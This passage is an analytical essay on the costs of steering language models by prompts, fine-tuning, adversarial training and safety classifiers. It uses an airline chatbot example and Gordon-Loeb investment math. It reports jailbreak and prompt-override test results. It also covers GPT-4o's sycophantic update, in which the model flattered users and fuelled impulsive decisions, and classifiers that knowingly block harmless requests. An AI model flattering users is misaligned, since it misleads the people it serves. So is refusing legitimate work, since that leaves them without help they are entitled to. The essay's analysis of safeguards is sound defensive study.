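Prompting also has an advantage when the model has to reason from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave the same invented facts to the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning. One set of 3,600 examples described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name.

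The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then tended to give the names that had followed descriptions in its training examples. An assistant fine-tuned on "gold members can receive a certificate for a cancelled flight" might similarly have trouble answering when a passenger asks who can receive a certificate.

Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed this by having a model read the training documents in a prompt and write out what followed from them, including the reversed statements. When these inferences were added to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting. The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and prompting was smaller on a richer set of 2,200 documents about invented categories, where other facts could help the model work out a reversal. On that set, fine-tuning with the added inferences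 sometimes beat prompting.

Prompting also had limits, because the model became confused as the context grew longer. For the largest sets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents. Prompting suits a few pages of refund policy but may work less well for a large library of manuals.

### When users push back

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the concept test on larger Gemma models, comparing prompts with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations. Training sets these numbers from labelled examples without changing the model's weights. On a model with 27 billion weights, the prompt scored higher both at introducing a concept (1.55 to 1.27) and at suppressing one (1.26 to 1.03).

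The result changed when users asked the model to disregard its system prompt. In a test with 20 simple rules, the prompt scored 0.28 and the steering vector scored 0.73. On a smaller model, with 12 billion weights, the scores were 0.43 and 0.87. Prompts probably did worse on the larger model because it was better at following the user's instructions. Repeating the rule after the user's message lowered the scores further. Models trained to rank a system prompt above the user's messages should resist such requests better than these did, but that resistance would come from training.

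*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with personalities. The researchers gave three small open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one, by system prompt, by steering and by fine-tuning. Users then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The prompted models returned most easily to an ordinary assistant's manner, and the fine-tuned models kept their personas best on average. This test may overstate the advantage of training, since a model prompted to play a role has good reason to stop when the user asks. A model might follow a prompted refund rule more firmly, because the rule isn't a role.

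Maiya and colleagues report that training did little harm to general ability. However, the Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent after training on a persona meant to tell hard truths. Its score on a different test rose by more than 10 points, and the training was not meant to cause either change.

On safety tasks, the evidence is mixed. When OpenAI taught GPT-3.5 Turbo which instructions take priority, training worked far better than a prompt that explained the ranking. But in Google's calendar test, a warning about private data protected Gemini 2.0 from the strongest attack far better than adversarial training protected Gemini 2.5. The warning described exactly what the attackers wanted. A developer who can describe the harm that precisely should try a prompt first and check how many legitimate requests it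 blocks.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. The teacher is a model that has the prompt, and the student, often a copy of the same model, does not. For a user's request x and the reply so far, training reduces

KL( π_teacher(· | prompt, x, reply so far) ‖ π_student(· | x, reply so far) )

which is zero when the two give the next token the same probabilities. Suppose the refund policy leads the teacher to begin with "Unfortunately" 90 percent of the time and "Certainly" 10 percent, while the student's figures are 40 and 60. The divergence is 0.55. If training moves the student to 80 and 20, it falls to 0.04.

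If the teacher writes the replies, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the replies and learns from the probabilities that the prompted teacher gives at each step. The method trained the effects of prompts for medical questions and safety classification into the student's weights, with higher accuracy and less loss of other abilities than earlier methods.

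Some versions use whole replies instead of probabilities, as Anthropic did with its workplace dilemmas. Maiya and colleagues began their character training in a similar way. A larger model with the persona in its prompt wrote the preferred replies, and the student wrote the rejected ones without the persona. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the student to favour the larger model's replies over its own.

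Distillation saves the cost of reading the prompt. If the airline's policy takes up 2,000 tokens and the assistant writes a million replies a month, the model reads 2 billion fewer tokens a month. The trained weights needn't make the model more expensive to run. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that LoRA's added weights can be merged into the model, although this is impractical for a supplier that serves many customers' versions at once.

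The airline could no longer read the policy its assistant follows, or correct it by editing a sentence. The prompt might not work as a backup either. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled model its original prompt again often made it worse, even on questions it answered correctly without the prompt. Training the model to give similar answers with and without the prompt reduced this harm in 12 of 14 setups. It would make sense for the airline to distil stable habits, such as how to decline politely, and leave this month's refund rules in the prompt.

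A similar method can replace a safety classifier on a phone or other small device. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), adding a safety classifier to a Llama 3 model with about a billion weights raised its safety score from 71 to 99 percent, but also raised computation from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations per token and doubled the memory needed. The researchers then trained a numerical prompt, like the one in *HiRoute*, to reproduce the combined behaviour of the two models.

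### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI used both training and prompting to fix the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made it worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

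The usual tests before release looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged this trial partly by the same kind of ratings it had just added to the training, so the trial was unlikely to expose the bias in those ratings. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

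OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer, published the old and new prompts side by side after someone extracted them from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old system prompt for the flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. The fault was in the training, which outsiders could not inspect, although they could easily compare the prompts.

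Restoring the old model was fairly quick because OpenAI still had its weights. Training a less sycophantic successor took longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published more than three months later, describes how the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common in replies to free users and 75 percent less common in replies to paying users.

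The system card also says that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in post-training. That fits the episode, but OpenAI gives no figures for the prompt change, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

More recent results suggest that a prompt can greatly reduce sycophancy, but with side effects. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, their failure rates ranged from 26.2 to 64.4 percent. A prompt to put accuracy first lowered the rate for all eight. But it also made the models withhold support more often in 110 other conversations where the user deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. Contrasting training examples, like those in *A3*, can directly teach models to distinguish deserved support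 from sycophancy.

Training can also create the habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that, in five families of open models, this habit comes from post-training.

### Costs and weaknesses of each method

The table adds adversarial training and safety classifiers to the comparison. Its figures come from different models and tests, so they give an idea of scale but can't be used to rank the methods precisely. The results of every method that changes weights are difficult to inspect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

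| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | Three sentences made six models safer; an optimised prompt took 1,839 to 7,051 attempts | From one example, to restore refusals, to about 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 | 18,910 extra labelled snippets over three rounds for Redwood's filter | Written rules, synthetic training data and usually a separate model |
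| Cost per use | The model reads the prompt every time it runs | None once the new weights are merged | Little or none | From about 1 percent extra for Anthropic's final design to more than double on a small device |
| Time to change | Hours | 12 hours for an automated repair of Gemma 4; over three months from GPT-4o's rollback to GPT-5 | A new round of attacks, labelling and training | Immediate for the threshold; new attacks may require retraining the classifier |
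| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore the old weights, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o | Restore the old weights | Switch it off |
| Ease of inspection | Anyone can read it, but its effects can be surprising | People can read the examples, but even number sequences can carry a trait | People can read the attacks, but the model may learn only their style | People can read the rules and scores, but not the weights |
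| Behaviour under attack | Scored 0.28 out of 2 when users told a large Gemma model to ignore it | Refusal training cut the strongest attack's success against a Llama 3 model from 48.8 to 14.3 percent | Adding latent adversarial training cut that to 6.8 percent; a new attack on Gemini 2.5 reached 94.6 percent | Cut the success of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent; a public contest still produced a universal one |

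## How much effort does a given cost of failure justify?

An airline whose assistant already has a good prompt can work out whether training is worth adding. Training pays when

N × c × (p₀ − p₁) > F

where N is the number of conversations, c the cost of one failure, p₀ and p₁ the failure rates before and after training, and F the set-up cost. Suppose training lowers the rate of false promises from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, each false promise costs $5, and the training costs $20,000. (These figures are invented, like those in the sums that follow, except where a named source gives them.) Training then saves 4 cents per conversation, and the airline breaks even at 500,000 conversations. If a false promise cost $500, 5,000 conversations would be enough.

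This calculation can easily overstate the benefit of training. The starting rate p₀ should be the failure rate with the best prompt the airline can write. If an afternoon spent rewriting the prompt would lower the rate from 1 to 0.4 percent, training saves only 1 cent per conversation, and the airline needs 2 million conversations to break even. N should also count only the conversations that take place before the airline has to train again. If the supplier replaces its model every six months, N can include at most six months of conversations.

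If a safety classifier also costs k per conversation to run, the left side becomes N × (c(p₀ − p₁) − k). A classifier that costs 5 cents per conversation and saves 4 cents loses money however many passengers use the assistant.

### How much to spend

The airline can also choose how much to spend. Let x be its spending on training and testing, v the expected loss if it spends nothing, and s(x) the share of that loss that remains after spending x. The airline wants to minimise

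x + v·s(x)

so it should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on how s falls. Suppose first that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever loss is left, so that s = e^(−x/a), where a sets how much money it takes to make a difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − (v/a)·e^(−x/a) = 0, so x = a·ln(v/a)

When v is below a, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the airline should spend nothing.

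Suppose failures get harder to find as the easy ones disappear, so that s = 1/(1 + x/a). If a is $10,000, the first $10,000 halves the loss, the next halving takes another $20,000, and the one after that takes another $40,000. The best amount to spend is a(√(v/a) − 1), or zero when v is below a. The table compares the two curves.

| Expected loss with no spending | Best spending, steady returns | Loss that remains | Best spending, fading returns | Loss that remains |
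|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $500,000 | $39,000 | $10,000 | $61,000 | $71,000 |
| $500 million | $108,000 | $10,000 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |

Raising the cost of failure 1,000-fold, from $500,000 to $500 million, raises the best amount to spend less than threefold on the first curve and about 37-fold on the second. At $500 million, choosing the wrong curve makes that amount wrong by a factor of 20. The shape of the returns therefore matters as much as the cost of failure, and developers rarely know that shape. Adversarial training added almost nothing to the reliability of Redwood's injury filter on ordinary text, which suggests diminishing returns.

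### The 37 percent rule

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) made a similar calculation for companies protecting their data. They showed that, for two broad families of curves, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. Both curves above belong to those families. With steady returns, the best share of the expected loss to spend is ln(v/a) ÷ (v/a), which peaks at 1/e when v is about 2.7 times a. With fading returns, the share peaks at 25 percent when v is four times a. The shares are usually much lower. In the table, they are 8 and 12 percent for a loss of $500,000, and less than half a percent for a loss of $500 million.

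Gordon and Loeb also found that the weakest system isn't always the best place to spend. In one of their families, protection becomes extremely expensive when an attack is already very likely to succeed. With a potential loss of $400,000, for example, spending is worthwhile only if the attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Refusal training for an open-weight model may be similar, since anyone can fine-tune the refusals away. A developer worried about weapons might reduce the risk more by filtering the pretraining data.

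The 37 percent limit depends on the choice of curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered curves on which a company can buy complete protection for a finite price. If $90 removes an expected loss of $100, and each dollar removes the same share of it, the company should spend the whole $90. Willemson found curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised this to nearly 100 percent. Willemson also remarked that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of curves describes a real threat, which is a more damaging objection.

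Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) that the rule can fail, though they note that mathematicians have extended it to many more curves. They recommend a procedure that doesn't require knowing the whole curve, in which a company keeps spending until its next $1 million would reduce its expected loss by less than $1 million. In one of their examples, data worth $100 million has a 20 percent chance of being breached. On the curve they assume, the first million reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million, so the company spends $4 million.

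An airline could treat rounds of adversarial training the same way. After each round, it would estimate how many false promises that round prevented, multiply by the cost of each, and compare the result with the price of another round. This method is probably the most useful part of the theory for the airline, because it requires an estimate only for the next round.

Gordon and Loeb limited their model to a single threat with a fixed probability and losses that are not catastrophic. The most dangerous uses of language models meet neither condition.

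### Unknown rates and determined attackers

Every calculation so far needs a failure rate. After 30,000 test conversations without a failure, the airline knows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A million real conversations could therefore produce anywhere from 0 to 100 failures. If each failure costs $5, 100 of them cost $500, so the uncertainty hardly matters. It matters much more if each failure costs $10 million, because 100 of them would cost $1 billion.

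Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concludes that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk that AI will help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The company therefore relied on judgement, identifying the most likely routes to such harm and committing to put "significant obstacles" in their way.

A later Anthropic report, from August 2026, does give numbers for new kinds of biological weapon. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), summarises them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave each well-resourced group a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of succeeding, and each success a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of leading to the weapon's use. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of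 an accidental release.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. With steady returns, a 400-fold error in the expected loss changes the best spending by only about 6a, because the natural logarithm of 400 is about 6. With fading returns, the same error changes it roughly 20-fold. A company could therefore be badly wrong about the stakes and still spend a sensible amount only if its returns are steady.

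The failure rate can also rise with the stakes, because people decide whether an attack is worth their time. In Anthropic's public contest of 2025, the four participants who got answers to all eight forbidden questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Few people would work for 50 hours to get a $200 certificate from an airline, so a defence that strong would stop most deliberate attempts to get one, but it would hardly deter someone who wants a weapon.

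That comparison fails once somebody publishes the method, since the next attacker needs only minutes. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak for its weapons safeguards. It calculates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Both measures can shorten the time during which a jailbreak is useful, though neither makes the model harder to break. Calculations like Gordon and Loeb's leave this effect out because they fix the number of attacks in advance.

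### Failures that arrive together

The same weights produce every reply, so one flaw can cause thousands of failures. If 0.2 percent of replies contain a false promise, independently of one another, the airline can expect about 1,000 false promises in 500,000 conversations a year, at a cost of about $5,000. The number will rarely exceed 1,100. If instead there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that a bad update makes every reply wrong, the expected cost is still $5,000, but the airline pays nothing in most years and $2.5 million in a bad one. The change that corrupted Grok's posts in July 2025 was this second kind of failure.

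The formula x + v·s(x) treats the two cases alike because it uses only the average. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company is indifferent between gambles with the same average, but concede that this becomes unrealistic for enormous losses. Most people would rather pay the expected loss than run a small risk of ruin, so they would spend more than the formula implies. Insurance can cover some of the difference when the loss is money, but it can't replace lives.

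### Losses that other people bear

A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes will tend to spend too little on preventing it. If the airline bore a tenth of the $500,000 expected loss and its passengers bore the rest, then with steady returns it would minimise its own costs by spending $16,000 instead of $39,000. The total remaining loss would be $100,000, ten times what it would be if the airline counted everyone's losses. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe an extension of the model that adds outsiders' losses to the company's own before working out the best spending.

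The courts can also shift the loss back to the company, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. According to the tribunal, quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. If that argument had succeeded, false promises would have cost the airline almost nothing, and the savings alone would not have justified training the chatbot to avoid them, however many conversations it handled.

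The tribunal instead ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. If every false promise led to an order of that size, and training again cost C$20,000 and lowered the failure rate from 1 to 0.2 percent, the airline would break even after about 3,100 conversations. But few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If only one wronged passenger in 100 did, the airline would need about 308,000 conversations to break even, even though the passengers lost just as much. An airline that counts only the claims it pays, and not the complaints, staff time and lost business that the other 99 may cause, will therefore underestimate the harm.

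*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Reasonable care does not require perfection, so a company that could show what it had tested and fixed might stand a better chance in a similar case. A small airline therefore has a reason both to test its chatbot and to keep records of the tests.

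Compensation can't work for the worst harms. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. No AI company could pay for such an event. It would go bankrupt, and other people would bear the remaining losses.

### What a refusal costs

More caution usually means more refusals of legitimate requests, and these belong in the sum too. Let q be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when

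q·H > (1 − q)·R, which means q > R / (R + H)

If a needless refusal costs the airline $10 in staff time and a false promise costs $200, the airline should block a reply when the chance that it contains a false promise exceeds about 5 percent. If the harm would cost $10 million, the threshold falls to one in a million, and almost all the replies the classifier blocks will be legitimate.

Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless and low-risk requests as well as dangerous ones. The company calls this a safety margin and made it wider than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

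But a needless refusal sometimes costs far more than $10. People who defend computer systems need to find the same flaws as people who attack them, so refusing a defender's request may leave open a flaw that an attacker later uses. If a needless refusal costs $10,000 on average, the threshold for a $10 million harm rises to about one in 1,000. Anthropic's compromise is to try to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while allowing many requests to find easier ones.

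Anthropic has also narrowed the margin in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, wrote out the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. With better labels and the same threshold, the new version blocks far fewer harmless biology questions and, in Anthropic's tests, still generally catches the harmful ones.

### A ceiling, another layer, or no release

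A developer who can't put a price on a death can set a limit on risk instead. The airline might allow no more than ten false promises per million conversations and spend whatever it takes to meet that limit. The cost again depends on whether returns are steady or fade. If a = $10,000, cutting the expected loss to a thousandth of its original value costs $69,000 with steady returns and about $10 million with fading ones.

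A limit also has to hold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February, adding regular reports meant to quantify the risk, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other routes to a weapon. He argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't have applied, since a commitment they drop in such cases is worth little. Anthropic could fairly reply that a badly drawn threshold wastes effort on the wrong danger, but that argument is more convincing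 when a company changes the threshold well before a model comes near it.

Adding a different kind of safeguard can be cheaper than improving the first. Take the loss of $500 million with fading returns, and suppose the company divides its money between two safeguards that fail independently. The share of loss that remains is then

1 / [(1 + x₁/a)(1 + x₂/a)]

and the best plan is to spend about $358,000 on each, which leaves an expected loss of about $368,000. The total cost, counting both spending and remaining loss, is about $1.1 million, compared with $4.5 million for a single safeguard. The second safeguard helps because its first dollars do the most good. With steady returns there would be no gain, since a dollar achieves the same wherever the company spends it. Attackers who look for inputs that defeat both safeguards will also eat into the saving.

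A developer should not release a system if even the best available plan costs more than the system is worth. Suppose release would earn $1 million. With steady returns, protecting against the $500 million loss costs about $118,000 in total, so release is worthwhile. With fading returns, protection costs more than $1 million even with two safeguards, so the developer should not release the system.

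Waiting is a milder option, and it is worth most when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose a system would earn $10 million a month for the next year and has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, which a three-month test would find nine times in ten. If the flaw would cause $5 billion of permanent damage, releasing now would bring in $120 million against an expected loss of $50 million, for a net $70 million. Testing first would cut income to $90 million and the expected loss to about $5 million, for a net of about $85 million. But if the company could notice the flaw and withdraw the system after $50 million of damage, the expected loss from releasing now would be only $500,000, and the company should release the system immediately.

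A company can also release a model to only some people. Anthropic gives some organisations access without its weapons classifiers, after checking who they are, why they need it and how they protect their information. In August 2026 it disclosed a model, called Model 2 in its report, that it uses internally and has no plans to release. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, or too dangerous. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff and agents still run it.

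### Anthropic's tiers and its severity scale

Anthropic sorts its models into tiers by how much harm they could do, and sets stronger safeguards for the higher tiers. A model moves from the second tier to the third when it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when the company can't rule this out. The third tier adds classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower and stronger ones that check them afterwards, and the bounties and outside monitoring already mentioned. It also has a plan for responding to new jailbreaks, often within one to ten days.

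The 2025 safeguards report explains why Anthropic stopped there. The company considered reading its policy as requiring complete protection, but rejected this because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits. So even for weapons that could kill thousands, it informally weighed the costs of more protection against the benefits.

That judgement relies on an assumption about how much help attackers need. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks, and it acknowledges weaker protection against someone who needs only a little help. Mowshowitz thinks the danger from such people could be substantial, because a group may lack just one or two steps that a single conversation might supply. If so, much of the expected loss could remain even if a defence made universal jailbreaks very rare.

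To decide which jailbreaks matter most, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity that runs from 0 to 4. Each step up is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

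They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity, so adding scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities, as an expected-loss calculation multiplies probability by damage.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

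Measuring harm against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it works less well as a measure of total danger. If several companies release stronger models at once, each can use the others' models as the baseline, and every jailbreak looks less severe even as attackers gain more help. Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk and the added risk given that other models exist, which Mowshowitz welcomes. The severity scale doesn't assign a monetary value to each level, and "several times" is not a fixed number, so a company can use the scale to rank repairs but not to decide how much to spend on them.

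### Eleven months without the filter

All these calculations assume that the safeguard is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which it was not. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no monitoring system flagged the gap.

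Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither.

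Sixty-two conversations in 133 million exchanges is a small number, but Anthropic raised its February estimate of the biological risk from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry is that other similar gaps may exist.

The arithmetic supports that worry. If a share u of the risk bypasses a safeguard, and the safeguard leaves a share s of the rest, the share that remains is

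u + (1 − u)·s

Suppose a classifier stops all but 0.1 percent of the harm it screens, and 1 percent of the harm never reaches it. About 1.1 percent remains. Halving the classifier's misses barely changes this figure, while halving the share that bypasses it cuts the figure to about 0.6 percent. The real figure would be higher, because attackers can choose a route that the classifier doesn't cover. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

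So after a certain point, the next dollar is best spent checking that existing safeguards cover everything. The airline might do this very cheaply by sending a known bad request through its website, app and staff tools every day, and raising an alarm if any of them fails to block it.

### A legal duty to test

European law requires some of this effort for the largest models, even if the developer's own calculations wouldn't justify it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The duty has applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the European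 Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine justifies more effort because it adds to the developer's own expected loss. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. If it thought that skipping the tests carried a 1 percent chance of the full fine, it would have reason to spend up to €3 million on testing, even if a failure harmed only people with no connection to it.

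The Act does not specify how many hours of testing are required or what failure rate is acceptable. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The duty concerns what a developer did and recorded, so a company could technically comply with well-documented tests that find very little. How much effort companies must make in practice will depend largely on how good the Commission expects the attacks to be.

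The airline almost certainly does not have this duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand customer conversations uses far less, so the airline's effort will depend mainly on how much its false promises cost and who pays for them.
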